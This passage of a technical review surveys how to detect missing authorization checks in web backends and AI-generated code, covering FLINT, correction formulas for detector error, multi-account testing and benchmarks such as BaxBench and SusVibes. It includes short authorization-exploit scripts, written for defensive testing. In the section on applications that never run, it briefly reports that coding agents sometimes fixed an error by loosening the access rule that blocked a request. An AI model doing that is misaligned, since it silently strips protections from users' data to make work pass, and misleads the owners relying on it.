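### FLINT: a model proposes and a verifier decides

Yang and colleagues worry more about a model accepting a check that only looks right, as in the token-deletion code from the business-intelligence platform. In their tool, FLINT, the model lists the stored records that a request can select, the operations on those records and any lines that seem to restrict the caller. A conventional program, which the researchers call a symbolic verifier, then examines each of those lines. FLINT never prompts the model to judge whether an endpoint is safe.

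The verifier traces every value in a claimed check to its source, which can be the caller's identity, the request, a stored record or a constant. It also works out whether the check comes before the operation on every path through the code. In the token example, none of the values in the check came from the stored token, so the verifier rejects the check. The model can raise a suspicion by itself, but only a verified check can remove it. When the evidence is incomplete, FLINT reports a lead instead of a definite finding.

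FLINT found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications, and the researchers confirmed every one by attacking a running copy. In 40 cases the code had no authorization check, and in 41 it checked the wrong record. The other 31 had different faults, such as trusting a user ID from the request. A study that counted only absent checks would miss 72 of the 112. A tool that considers only changes to data, as RoleCast and CodeQL's C# rule do, could also miss many of the flaws, because 82 of them let a user read something.

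FLINT did less well in the test with 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed endpoints. These figures are averages over the repositories, and all the AI tools in the table used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Detector | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| The model alone, shown the same code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
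| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |

Two ordinary coding agents beat the specialised tool in Yang and colleagues' test, whereas the agent in Duarte and colleagues' test found only 3 of 30 flaws. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues told each agent which endpoint to examine, while Duarte and colleagues' agent had to find the right one in codebases with a median of 220 endpoints. In both studies, agents did well when directed to the right code.

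FLINT's 85.2% may also overstate how well the tool works, because the researchers developed it while running it on these same pairs and wrote new rules based on its failures. When they replaced the model with a larger one from the same company, the share of pairs FLINT told apart fell to 29.6%.

### Correcting a rate for missed flaws and false alarms

If researchers know a detector's recall and precision, they can correct the number of flaws that it reports. Let D be the number of reports, p the precision and r the recall. Then D × p of the reports are real, and these make up a share r of all the flaws, so:

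number of flaws = D × p / r

Suppose ABSENTIA is run on a collection of generated backends where the policy requires 1,000 checks, and it reports 120 of them missing. The uncorrected omission rate is 12%. With a precision of 51%, about 61 of the reports are real. With a recall of 19/30, or 63%, about 97 checks are actually missing, so the corrected rate is 9.7%. The false reports and the missed omissions partly cancel. Using the human reviewer's precision of 42% instead gives a corrected rate of 8.0%.

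The recall estimate is uncertain because it is based on 30 flaws. The 95% confidence interval for 19 out of 30 is about 46% to 78%. Combined with the two precision values, this range puts the omission rate between about 6.5% and 13.5%.

The correction is almost useless when recall is low. Suppose the agent that found 3 of 30 flaws audits the same backends and reports 12 missing checks. At its precision of 74%, about 9 are real. The interval for its recall runs from roughly 3.5% to 26%, so the corrected omission rate could be between 3% and 25%. If recall is zero, the formula is undefined.

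Another difficulty is that precision depends on how common the flaws are. If nearly every check is present, most alarms will be false even if the detector works exactly as before. It is safer to use the false-alarm rate f, which is the share of sound endpoints that the detector flags. If m is the omission rate and q is the share of all endpoints flagged, then:

q = r × m + f × (1 − m), which gives m = (q − f) / (r − f)

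Yang and colleagues published enough numbers to try the formula on FLINT. In the paired test, FLINT flagged 61 of the 69 vulnerable versions (r = 0.884) and 21 of the 69 fixed ones (f = 0.304). On five complete applications, it reported a definite finding for 385 of 786 endpoints (q = 0.490). With these values, the formula gives an estimated omission rate of 32%. But when the researchers had the model describe the 69 pairs again, FLINT flagged 34 of the fixed versions instead of 21. That raises f to 0.493 and lowers the estimated omission rate to slightly below zero.

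The 32% is also hard to believe because the researchers read the 24 findings in FLINT's top category for these applications and judged only eight to be real or plausible, with seven more of low impact. Another 111 findings concerned the public read endpoints of a single application, which the model itself classified as open by design. The false-alarm rate was measured on the fixed endpoints in the pairs, which all needed a check, so it doesn't apply to endpoints that were never meant to have one.

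### Established projects and generated code

Neither team tested its tool on vibe-coded applications. Half the codebases in BAC-BENCH have more than about 151,000 lines, and the benchmark includes only flaws that somebody noticed, reported and got fixed. A detector's recall on generated code could be higher or lower than its recall on BAC-BENCH.

Reading the code may not find a much larger share of flaws in an application just because it is small, although a small application has fewer endpoints to map and its flaws may be simpler. Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of the eight codebases with fewer than 100 endpoints. A single run found 68% of the flaws on average, close to the 63% for the full set, and all five runs missed two of the eight flaws.

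Recall could be lower because generated code may contain fewer clues to the policy. An application that never separates its customers' data may have neither an `account_id` column nor checks on other endpoints. Applications that let the browser query a Supabase database directly are also a problem for ABSENTIA, because their access rules are in the database and they may have few endpoints to map.

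Researchers could measure recall directly by taking generated applications with a written policy, removing some of the required checks and counting how many of the gaps a detector reports. Yang and colleagues did something similar with established projects. They changed 33 patched endpoints so that the original attacks worked again, for example by ignoring the result of a failed check. Of the 31 for which every detector gave an answer, FLINT flagged 24, Claude Code 27 and Codex CLI 30. Researchers testing generated code should remove every ownership check from some of the applications, because any left in place would reveal the rule to the detector.

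## What can be found by testing with several accounts

A tester who can run the application can log in as Bob, ask for Alice's invoice and see what comes back, without tracing every check through the code. Duarte and colleagues write that people currently establish which check an endpoint needs either by this kind of testing or by reading the source by hand. A positive result is an access that really happened, but someone still has to decide whether the access was wrong, and the test covers only the requests that the tester manages to send.

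### Testing the invoice API

The tester starts the billing service on their own computer, with a fresh database and invented customers, because the test will try to change and delete other people's records. The procedure is:

1. List the endpoints, using the routing code or an OpenAPI document, which is a machine-readable description of an API.
2. Set up four callers: two ordinary customers (Alice and Bob), an administrator, and a visitor who doesn't log in.
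3. Give Alice invoice 41 and Bob invoice 42. Put an invented phrase in each that appears nowhere else, such as "alice-7f3". The billing service has no endpoint for signing up or creating invoices, so the tester inserts all this directly into the database.
4. Write down whether the policy allows each request for each caller.
5. Send every request as Alice. If her own request fails, a failure for Bob proves nothing.
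6. Repeat the same requests as the other callers, restoring the database each time. Otherwise Alice's `DELETE` removes invoice 41, and later failures to find it look like refusals.
7. Compare each reply with Alice's, look at the stored invoice, and check the result against the policy.

For reading an invoice, the core of the test is only a few lines:

```python
for caller in (alice, bob, admin, visitor):
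    restore_database()
    reply = caller.get("/invoices/41")
    print(caller.name, reply.status_code, "alice-7f3" in reply.text)
```

Step 4 raises a question about the administrator. Under the policy in the first section, only the account that owns an invoice may see it, so an administrator would have no access. Suppose the owner, when asked, decides that administrators may open any invoice by its number to answer support calls, but may not change or delete it. In the filled table, the policy comes before the arrow and the observed result after it:

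| Request | Alice | Bob | Administrator | Visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /plans` | allow → prices | allow → prices | allow → prices | allow → prices |
| `GET /invoices` | own only → 41 | own only → 42 | own only → empty list | refuse → refused |
| `GET /invoices/41` | allow → invoice | refuse → **invoice** | allow → invoice | refuse → refused |
| `PUT /invoices/41` | allow → changed | refuse → unchanged | refuse → unchanged | refuse → unchanged |
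| `DELETE /invoices/41` | allow → deleted | refuse → still there | refuse → still there | refuse → still there |

One of the 20 results contradicts the policy. The omission rate is again 25%, because it is the share of the four endpoints, not of the table cells. The housing cooperative's policy for that cell would be "allow", so the same reply would be correct.

The table also shows when a repair blocks too many users. The repair in the first section blocks Bob, but it also blocks the administrator, who is supposed to have access. This is the same kind of mistake as in the OpenEMR repairs.

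Some flaws appear only in the visitor's column, which is easy to leave out. One such flaw, in Tenzai's online shop, let visitors delete products.

### Tools that work without a policy table

Several published tools automate most of these steps. They have no way to get the policy from the owner, so each one infers it from some part of the application's behaviour.

*AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) uses the application's own lists to determine which records each user may read. The tool searches the OpenAPI document for pairs of list and record paths, such as `/invoices` and `/invoices/{id}`. It requests the list as Alice and as Bob, and treats whatever appears in each user's list as readable by that user. It then requests Alice's invoices as Bob and Bob's as Alice, and reports a flaw if the server returns the record.

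To test AuthProbe, Barach wrote two versions of a small recruitment service, one without the ownership check and one with it. With two accounts and three job applications in each, AuthProbe reported seven high-severity findings on the flawed version and nothing on the corrected one. Six were cases of one user reading the other's records, and the seventh came from a separate probe that tries neighbouring numbers. All seven came from the same missing check. With 50 records per account, the total rose to 102 findings. Measuring a rate with a tool like this therefore requires grouping its findings by endpoint first.

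A more serious problem is that AuthProbe treats an account as entitled to everything its list request returns. If `GET /invoices` returned every customer's invoices to everyone, the tool would treat Alice and Bob as entitled to all of them and report no cross-account reads. Barach recognises that a list may not reflect ownership and says such a discrepancy would be worth reporting, but the published algorithm has no step for doing so.

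Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026), in *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks*, instead use the application's refusals to find missing checks. They extended EvoMaster, a fuzzer (a program that generates many requests and looks for faulty responses). The tool needs an OpenAPI document and logins for at least two users. Their rule for missed authorization checks compares how the server treats different ways of modifying a record. If the server forbids a user to delete a record but lets the same user overwrite it, a check is probably missing.

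This rule found the flaw that the researchers had planted in a small artificial API, in all ten runs. It found nothing in 43 other APIs, eight of them deliberately insecure, in ten one-hour runs on each. Its recall on these APIs is unknown, because the researchers didn't establish how many such flaws there were to find, and only 15 of the 36 APIs in their main collection require a login. One likely cause of misses is that some of the insecure APIs let users change login details, so the fuzzer could invalidate its own test accounts. In an earlier experiment that left out the endpoints for changing login details, the fuzzer found a missing check in one of the eight.

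The rule also needs at least one refusal to compare with. An application that never checks ownership never refuses anyone on those grounds, so the rule can't be applied. RoleCast has a similar problem, since it stops reporting a missing check once most similar endpoints lack it too. The rule also can't be applied if the server returns "not found" instead of "forbidden", as it may do to hide which invoices exist.

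*BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) tests PHP applications, inferring the policy from what each role sees on its pages. The tool logs in under each role, follows links, fills in forms and records the requests the browser sends. If a request appears only for administrators, the tool tries it from an ordinary account. For requests that several roles can make, an AI model picks out the parameters that identify a record, and the tool replaces their values with identifiers that the current role shouldn't have.

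BACFuzz decides whether an attempt worked by recording the commands that the application sends to its database, rather than by relying on the reply. If the replaced identifier appears in the condition of a command that changes data, the application has probably carried out the request. The tool then tries again with other values, for example ten times, to rule out a coincidence.

The researchers ran BACFuzz on a set of PHP applications with 17 known access-control flaws, plus three popular applications in which an earlier static analysis had found nothing. It detected 16 of the 17 known flaws and reported 26 new ones that the researchers judged real, though the developers had not yet confirmed them. In the six largest applications, BACFuzz found seven new flaws and raised at least 11 false alarms. In the smaller ones, which had up to about 159,000 lines of code, it found 19 new flaws and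 raised no false alarms. The results for smaller applications are encouraging because most vibe-coded applications are in that range, but none of the three teams set out to test AI-written backends.

| Tool | What it uses in place of a stated policy | Main result | Would it report Bob reading invoice 41? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthProbe | the list that each account sees | found the planted flaw in one test service, with no reports on the corrected version | yes |
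| EvoMaster, rule for missed checks | refusals of similar requests | found the planted flaw in one artificial API, and nothing in 43 others | no, because the rule covers only changes and deletions |
| BACFuzz | the pages that each role sees | found 16 of 17 known flaws and 26 new ones | probably not, because it looks for commands that change data |

Two of the three tools would therefore not report the simplest example in this field. This gap is serious because most of the new flaws that Yang and colleagues found let a user read data.

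### False alarms

False alarms most often come from assuming that every record is private to the person who created it. *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (2025) describes an earlier tool built on the rule that user B may never access what user A produced, and notes that the rule doesn't fit every kind of resource. Sahin and colleagues give exceptions such as a forum moderator who may delete other people's messages, and a child's guardians, who may share the same kindergarten records but can't access another family's. Another exception is a link that lets anyone who has it open a document, which Yang and colleagues don't count as a flaw.

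A false alarm can also come from the way a server words its refusals. Some servers send an error page with status code 200, which normally means success. A test that looks only at the code will record a leak. AuthProbe guards against this by requiring the reply to be a record with the requested number, but this reply would still pass:

```json
{"id": 41, "error": "this invoice belongs to another account"}
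```

Barach also has the tool fetch each record as its owner. Comparing the two replies could reveal the difference, but the published algorithm never does this. Searching Bob's reply for "alice-7f3" is more reliable if the endpoint normally returns the field containing that phrase.

Even a clear success message doesn't prove that a write changed any data. Dharmaadi and colleagues describe a WordPress plugin that reports that it has updated a user who doesn't exist, although nothing in the database has changed. The procedure for the invoice API therefore includes checking the stored invoice.

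Watching the database can also cause errors. In the shop software OpenCart, BACFuzz set a parameter to 0 and then to 1, and both numbers happened to appear in an unrelated command that deletes shopping carts. In a forum application, the test itself created a new topic that the user was allowed to edit, but BACFuzz treated it as another user's because it wasn't on the list the tool had made earlier. Restoring the database before each request would prevent the forum error but not the coincidence in OpenCart.

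### Misses

A test can't find a flaw in an endpoint that it never calls. If an agent adds `GET /invoices/{id}/pdf` and no page links to it, a crawler won't find it, and neither will a tool that works from an outdated OpenAPI document. Taking the list of endpoints from the routing code is safer. Even a listed endpoint may go untested if the request is malformed. When Bob's `PUT` lacks a required field, the server may reject it before the point where it should compare accounts, and the tester may mistake this for an authorization failure. Sahin and colleagues reduce the problem by reusing requests that worked earlier in the session.

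Testers working from outside can also miss absent checks when identifiers are hard to guess. Barach's main example is McHire, a recruitment platform that numbered its applicants in sequence. In 2025 two researchers found that they could read other applicants' chats by counting down from a known number, which put about 64 million records within reach (the vendor disputes the scale and says the researchers viewed only a handful). If McHire had used long random strings, an outsider would have had trouble naming any record to request. A tester with a local copy can take identifiers from the database and find missing checks that an attacker could exploit only after learning an identifier some other way. A study should report whether it counts these cases, because they pose a different danger even though the check is still missing.

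Some forbidden writes succeed without any visible sign. In an employee management system that Dharmaadi and colleagues tested, a forbidden deletion succeeded but produced only a redirect, which looks much like a refusal. BACFuzz found this flaw because it monitored the database. It missed only one known flaw, in the shop software PrestaShop. PrestaShop received a module's name in the request and replaced it with the module's number before changing the database, so the value that BACFuzz was looking for never appeared.

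Finally, a rule may depend on the state of a record. Suppose customers may correct the address on their own invoice until they have paid it. If both test invoices are unpaid, the table will show Alice's change as allowed and correct, even if the application also lets her change paid invoices. The tester needs a row for each state that affects the rule. Dharmaadi and colleagues leave flaws of this kind to future work.

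### Which parts of the policy the method can supply

Testing with several accounts works best for checking whether one customer can access something that belongs to another customer with the same role. Most application owners would agree on whether to allow this, and the database usually shows who owns what.

A program can work out much of this part of the policy table. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a proxy that stands between users and an existing application and blocks forbidden requests. The proxy determines ownership by following foreign keys, which are columns that link a record to a row in another table, such as the `account_id` of an invoice. A tester could use the same method to fill in the ownership cells for an undocumented application. The proxy's rule, permitted(principal, action, resource), includes the action, so it can treat reading and deleting differently, unlike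 the two-part relation in the first section. In a test on a deliberately vulnerable API, the main version of the proxy blocked all 150 attack requests and none of 810 legitimate ones. The 150 attacks were five scenarios repeated 30 times, so the result is better evidence that the proxy is consistent than that it stops many kinds of attack.

Foreign keys are less helpful when data is meant to be shared. In the team workspace described earlier, they don't show whether the whole team may edit a task or only its author. Similarly, Ndebugre's proxy had to treat "snapshots" in Grafana, a monitoring application, as a separate kind of object because they are meant to be open to anyone with the right key.

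A role's permissions are also difficult to infer. BACFuzz treats an action as forbidden if it doesn't appear on the role's pages, which is often but not always right. Business rules are even harder to infer. For example, if the billing service requires a second person to approve large refunds, an employee who approves their own refund may pass every ownership test. The tester can check any of these rules once somebody has put them in the table, but can't learn them from the accounts alone.

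### Testing many generated applications

One billing service is easy to test by hand, but a study of generated code might involve a thousand, and their interfaces may all differ. One may return an invoice at `/invoices/41` and another at `/api/bills?number=41`. One may require a confirmed email address to sign up and another an invitation code, so a script written for one will fail on many others.

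Machine time is less of an obstacle. Dharmaadi and colleagues allowed BACFuzz up to 24 hours to collect requests and another 24 to attack. But in their smallest application, of about 500 lines, it collected the requests in 79 seconds and found the known flaw two seconds into the attack. A person still had to provide an account for each role and either log in or write a login script. In a study of a thousand applications, this setup would take most of the effort.

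BaxBench, a benchmark for generated backends, avoids this work by fixing the endpoints in advance, so the same test works on many programs. When the design of each application is left open, an AI model could write the tests. In an example from *BlueCodeAgent* (2025), a model tests a function that displays user profiles by calling it as the profile's owner, as another user and as an administrator. The test passes only if the function refuses the other user. This rule is the model's guess, and it would be wrong for a club whose members can all see each other's profiles. It would be safer to have a person write a table of expected results in advance, and let the model find the sign-up page and match each application's endpoints to the table's rows.

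### Applications that never run

Some generated applications can't be tested because they don't start. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which measures how well models build complete web applications, reports that 14.0% of the applications from its five weakest models failed to start, while none from its top models did. Other applications start but don't let anyone log in. Of the failures in applications that did start, 20.4% were labeled "authorization issue", which covers broken sign-up, broken login and users who couldn't get the right role. That figure measures legitimate users' difficulties, so it isn't a rate of missing authorization checks.

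If a study leaves out the applications it couldn't test, the resulting prevalence may be too high or too low. Let s be the share of applications that the researchers could test, vₜ the prevalence of missing checks among those, and vᵤ the prevalence among the rest. The error is:

measured prevalence − true prevalence = (1 − s) × (vₜ − vᵤ)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 applications, of which 860 start, and 172 of those (20%) lack at least one required check. The true prevalence depends on the other 140:

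| Share of the 140 that lack a check | Flawed applications, of 1,000 | True prevalence | The measured 20% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 179 | 17.9% | too high |
| 20% | 200 | 20.0% | correct |
| 50% | 242 | 24.2% | too low |

Leaving out applications that don't run could make the measured figure too low or too high. A model that makes careless mistakes in the start-up code may also forget authorization checks, which would make the figure too low. But applications with elaborate permission systems have more parts that can break. If they crash because a table of roles is missing, while simpler ones with no checks run, the study loses some of its safest applications and the figure is too high.

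The exclusion can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a stronger model's applications all start and 22% of them lack a check. The weaker model appears safer at 20%, but if half of its excluded applications lack a check, its true prevalence is 24.2%.

Login problems make the estimate less certain. If another 160 of the 860 applications start but don't let the tester set up two working accounts, 700 remain. If 140 of these are flawed, the measured prevalence is still 20%. But the true prevalence across all 1,000 applications could be from 14%, if none of the 300 untested applications has a flaw, to 44%, if all of them do. Reading the code of a random sample of the 300 would narrow this range considerably.

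Whether to include applications that don't start depends on the purpose of the study. They matter for judging what a model writes on its first attempt, but hardly at all for estimating the risk to the public, because nobody can use them. An owner whose application won't start asks the agent to fix it. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an experiment on 400 generated applications, covers "complete, runnable" ones and describes coding agents as tools that keep working until the application runs. Allowing repairs means fewer applications are left out, but it can also affect the result, since Deng and colleagues found cases in which an agent fixed an error by loosening the rule that had blocked the request. A study should therefore report how many applications it generated, how many started, how many allowed two working accounts, and how many repair attempts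 the agent was allowed.

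## What benchmarks find when they attack generated backends

Benchmark designers can write the access policy first, give every model the same specification, and then attack the programs the models produce. Most researchers who audit finished applications have to work out the policy afterwards.

*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) contains 28 such specifications, called scenarios. Each describes a small backend, such as a shopping cart or a service for storing secrets, and lists the exact endpoints, the form of each request and the possible replies. Models have to write each backend in each of 14 web frameworks, which gives 392 tasks. The same tests work on every program for a scenario, whatever the programming language.

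The tests are either functional tests, which send ordinary requests and check that the program does what the specification describes, or exploits, which are attacks that security experts scripted for each scenario. In the notation of the first section, a functional test can use a pair (u, r) for which permitted(u, r) is true and require the server to answer. An authorization exploit uses a pair for which permitted(u, r) is false and checks whether the server answers anyway. The benchmark's author decides which requests are permitted, so nobody has to guess what an application's owner wanted. Pairs that no test or exploit covers remain unchecked.

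### What an exploit does

The exploit that Vero and colleagues print in full attacks a calculator. It sends the server expressions that contain system commands, looks for signs that the server ran one of them, and returns the name of the weakness if it did. An authorization exploit for the invoice API could follow the same pattern, provided the specification also had endpoints for signing up and creating invoices:

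```python
def attack_other_customers_invoice(app):
    alice = sign_up(app, "alice")
    bob = sign_up(app, "bob")
    number = alice.create_invoice(text="alice-7f3")

    reply = bob.get(f"/invoices/{number}")
    if reply.ok and "alice-7f3" in reply.text:
        return {"CWE-863"}
    return set()
```

This is the two-account test from the previous section, written as an exploit. If the reply to Bob contains Alice's phrase, the program gets the label CWE-863.

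If the phrase doesn't come back, the script returns an empty set, which is much less informative. The result is the same whether the program compares accounts correctly, Bob's sign-up failed, or the server crashed on his request. It is also the same if the program hides the invoice from Bob but would let him delete it, because the script never tries to delete it.

### The access-control results

BaxBench's exploits cover 13 CWE entries, but not CWE-862 (missing authorization) or CWE-639 (reaching another user's record by its identifier). A missing check therefore has to go under CWE-863 (incorrect authorization) or CWE-284 (a broad entry for improper access control). Ten of the 28 scenarios include a test for CWE-863 or CWE-284.

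Vero and colleagues tested 11 models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. For each weakness, they report the share of working programs (those that passed all the functional tests) on which the exploit succeeded. The table gives their results for prompts without security instructions. Its last column comes from von Arx and colleagues, who used their tool, AutoBaxBuilder, to generate new exploits for the same scenarios. They tested a different set of programs, some of them by newer models, so differences between the two columns reflect both the exploits and the models.

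| Scenario | Endpoints | Weakness | BaxBench's exploits succeeded | AutoBaxBuilder's exploits succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsubscribe | 1 | CWE-863 | 68% | 97% |
| SecretStorage | 4 | CWE-284 | 51% | 31% |
| SecretStorage | 4 | CWE-863 | 0% | no test |
| ImageTransfer | 2 | CWE-284 | 27% | 1% |
| FileSearch | 1 | CWE-284 | 22% | 31% |
| UserCreation | 2 | CWE-284 | 2% | 2% |
| CreditCardService | 2 | CWE-284 | 1% | no test |
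| ShoppingCartService | 3 | CWE-284 | 1% | no test |
| FrameExtract | 1 | CWE-284 | 1% | no test |
| Login | 2 | CWE-863 | 1% | 0% (of 3 programs) |
| ShopOverview | 4 | CWE-863 | 0% | 8% |
| UptimeService | 2 | CWE-284 | no test | 31% |
| UptimeService | 2 | CWE-863 | no test | 65% |

In seven of BaxBench's 11 tests, the exploit succeeded on 2% of the working programs or fewer. That fits the view that models usually get authorization right in small applications, even though the models tested were fairly old. Exploits succeeded more often in the other four tests, but some of those measure something other than authorization.

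The FileSearch figure probably reflects path traversal. The program searches files in a folder, and 22% of the working versions also failed the path traversal test. The two rates remained identical when Vero and colleagues changed the security instructions in the prompt (26% and 26% with one version, 7% and 7% with another), so a single attack apparently received both labels. Letting a caller reach files outside the folder is a serious flaw, but checking the caller's identity wouldn't fix it. ImageTransfer also has a path traversal test, with a 44% failure rate, and path traversal may partly explain its 27% figure.

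SecretStorage is closer to the invoice API because its users store private text. Half of the working programs failed the CWE-284 test, but almost none failed the CWE-863 test. The two exploits must therefore differ, and we can't tell from the labels whether one user could read another's secrets in those programs.

### Unsubscribe and the programs that drop out

The highest figure comes from Unsubscribe, a program with one endpoint that receives emails and takes people off a mailing list if the message contains the word "unsubscribe". Anyone can put a false sender address on an email, so the flaw is probably that a stranger can unsubscribe somebody else. This is arguably an authentication failure, because the program misidentifies the sender.

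Von Arx and colleagues found another problem with the 68% when their functional tests disagreed with BaxBench's. BaxBench's test emails had extra line breaks at the start and end, which the official email format doesn't allow. Programs that followed the format rejected these emails, failed the functional test and were left out of the calculation. The 68% therefore describes programs that accepted malformed emails, and the stricter programs might have done better or worse.

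This also distorts the comparison between models. For CWE-863, the rates range from 0% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to 33% for Qwen2.5 7B. Exploits in the other three scenarios that test for this weakness almost never succeed, so a model's rate depends almost entirely on its Unsubscribe programs. Suppose a model writes ten working programs for each of the four scenarios, and the exploit succeeds on 68% of its Unsubscribe programs and on none of the others. Its rate is 6.8/40, or 17%. If another model's programs are equally unsafe but only two of its Unsubscribe programs pass the functional tests, its rate is 1.36/32, or about 4%. The second model looks four times as safe only because fewer of its Unsubscribe programs work.

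Restricting the score to working programs is reasonable, because a backend that refuses every request would otherwise count as secure. But the resulting rate is only as reliable as the functional tests, and this matters more than usual for authorization. A test that sends a request as the wrong user, or requires an endpoint to be open when the owner would want it closed, excludes from the score the programs that have the authorization check.

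Login is an example from the other set of tests. One of AutoBaxBuilder's functional tests enforced the mistaken token requirement described earlier, which is presumably why only three programs passed all of the functional tests. The 0% in the table is based on those three programs.

### Newer overall scores

The 2025 scores are now mostly out of date. For 35% of the tasks, the best model then, o3-mini, produced a working program that resisted every exploit. Exploits succeeded on about half of each model's working programs. When von Arx and colleagues ran BaxBench later, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, now about a year old itself, reached 60%. Of its programs, 81% worked, so about a quarter of the working ones were exploitable. The comparison slightly favors the newer model because the researchers left out the tests for resource exhaustion, which they considered unreliable.

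These totals combine all the weaknesses, so the improvement may have little to do with authorization. In the original results, unsafe handling of text in web pages and log files was far more common than access-control failure, and a model could raise its score a lot by fixing only the text handling.

In BaxBench, a model normally writes the whole program in one reply. Von Arx and colleagues also tried agents that could run and revise the code, and told them to write their own tests for correctness and security. For comparison, they prompted the same models for a single reply and included a general security reminder in the prompt.

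| Model | Single reply: working | Single reply: working and secure | Agent: working | Agent: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% | 52% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80% | 70% | 81% | 54% |

The agents got more of GPT-5's programs to work, but the share of working programs that an exploit could break rose from 9% to 20%. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, that share rose from 13% to 33%. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the agents may not have caused the increase. Still, the results give no reason to assume that an agent would add what a single reply leaves out.

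### Twice as many flaws in the same programs

AutoBaxBuilder uses an AI model, GPT-5 in the main experiment, to write functional tests and exploits from a specification. It keeps an exploit only if the exploit succeeds on a version of a program with the flaw and fails on a version without it. Von Arx and colleagues had it write new exploits for BaxBench's 28 scenarios, then attacked the same generated programs with both the new exploits and BaxBench's original ones. The new exploits marked more than twice as many programs as insecure.

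False alarms don't seem to explain much of the difference. One of the researchers read all 71 new exploits and found only one unsound. In 11 scenarios, the new exploits tested for the same weakness as the experts' exploits but more thoroughly, for example by trying more versions of an attack. In six, they covered additional weaknesses.

However, among the 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the experts' exploits from BaxBench caught 164 that the new exploits missed. Most of the misses concerned passwords stored as plain text.

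The doubling puts a limit on the recall of the original exploits. Let a be the number of programs that BaxBench's exploits flagged and b the number that the new ones flagged. If the new flags are nearly all correct, at least b programs are insecure, so:

recall of BaxBench's exploits ≤ a / b < 1/2

The experts' attacks thus caught fewer than half of the insecure programs, even though they were written for these particular specifications and refined on sample programs. The new exploits are also incomplete, as the 164 misses show, and a third set might find more insecure programs. Any rate measured with exploits is therefore a minimum.

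Much of the increase appears to come from improper input validation, such as accepting a malformed email address, so it does not justify doubling the authorization figures. In one breakdown by von Arx and colleagues, the new exploits flagged 48% of working programs for input validation, 4% for CWE-863 and 2% for CWE-284. Adding up their results scenario by scenario gives a smaller gap, with about 19% for input validation, 7% for CWE-863 and 4% for CWE-284. Input validation flaws are also more open to dispute. One exploit penalised login services for answering a malformed address with error code 401 instead of 422, although the specification allowed both.

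The choice of attacks affects measured authorization failures most in individual scenarios. BaxBench had no access-control test for UptimeService, which monitors whether other services are running, so its results could not reveal a problem there. AutoBaxBuilder generated a test for CWE-863, and 65% of the working programs failed it.

An exploit can also fail because its target doesn't exist. For FrameExtract, which extracts pictures from videos, AutoBaxBuilder wrote an attack that relied on an endpoint called `/uploads`. The specification doesn't mention this endpoint, but the program the AI used for practice happened to have it. Many other programs rightly didn't, so the attack couldn't succeed on them, regardless of how safely they handled files.

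### Larger scenarios

BaxBench has 54 endpoints in 28 scenarios, or about two each, and no scenario has more than five. That leaves little room for some of the mistakes described earlier. A program with one endpoint can't protect the invoice page and forget the PDF download, and a program with two is unlikely to have managers who are responsible for some boards and not others. (BaxBench also scores whole programs, so a program with one unprotected endpoint counts the same as one with four.)

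Von Arx and colleagues used AutoBaxBuilder to create 40 new scenarios. The ten hardest have about five endpoints each, and seven of those ten include a test for incorrect authorization. Across those seven scenarios, 2% to 16% of working programs failed the test, with a median of 5%. In MergeInvoice, an invoicing service, 5 of 104 working programs failed.

So authorization flaws did not become widespread when the programs grew from two endpoints to five. Theori's explanation for the flaws in its large content-management system could still be right, because that system had far more endpoints and more complicated roles. The 5% is a minimum, for the same reason as the other exploit-based rates.

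A few tests had very different results. For a task board that exports data to a spreadsheet, 97% of the working programs failed the CWE-863 test. For TemplateForge, all 79 working programs failed the CWE-284 test, but only 4% failed the CWE-863 test.

When programs in 14 frameworks and by many models nearly all fail the same test, the models may share a weakness, or the exploit may test for a rule that the specification never stated. AutoBaxBuilder's procedure is meant to ensure that a program can work and still resist the attack, but that doesn't show that the specification required the protection. Reading the specification may not settle the question either, because the four reviewers mentioned earlier often disagreed about whether a specification was ambiguous.

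A successful authorization exploit reveals a flaw only if the specification, or common sense about private data, rules out the access. Vero and colleagues' claim that a successful exploit guarantees an insecure backend therefore holds for SQL injection but not for every authorization exploit. Publishing the access rule next to each exploit would let readers judge whether it reveals a flaw.

### Features that people once got wrong

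*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the policy from the maintainers of real projects. Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from 100 Python projects. Each task concerns a feature with a vulnerability that the maintainers later fixed. The researchers remove the feature from the vulnerable version, and a coding agent has to write it again from a description that doesn't mention security. The project's tests then check whether the new feature works, and tests based on the maintainers' fix check whether it is safe.

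The maintainers' fix is good evidence of what they intended, but their tests may accept only one solution. For example, a test that checks for the reply "forbidden" would fail a program that hides the record by returning "not found". Zhao and colleagues therefore read every security test and rewrote those that depended on details of the original fix.

The agents work in codebases that average 236,000 lines, so SusVibes is closer to professional development than BaxBench. It has no separate figure for authorization. Its nearest category, broken access control, combines 14 CWE entries. Some cover path traversal and forged requests, and four (CWE-284, 285, 639 and 863) deal directly with authorization, but CWE-862 is again absent.

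For this category, Zhao and colleagues compare two models in several kinds of project, using the working solutions to see how many were also secure:

| Kind of project | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Data science | 0% | 16.7% |
| Developer tools | 33.3% | 0% |
| AI | 0% | 50% |

Fractions as round as a sixth, a third and a half suggest that each figure is based on a handful of tasks. That is enough to show that agents can fail at access control in real codebases, but too few to compare the models or estimate how often a check is missing. The benchmark's overall results are worse than BaxBench's. Of one agent's solutions, 57% worked and only 12% were also secure, but these results cover 79 kinds of weakness, not just access control. The benchmark also uses features that a human programmer had already got wrong, so its tasks are probably harder than average.

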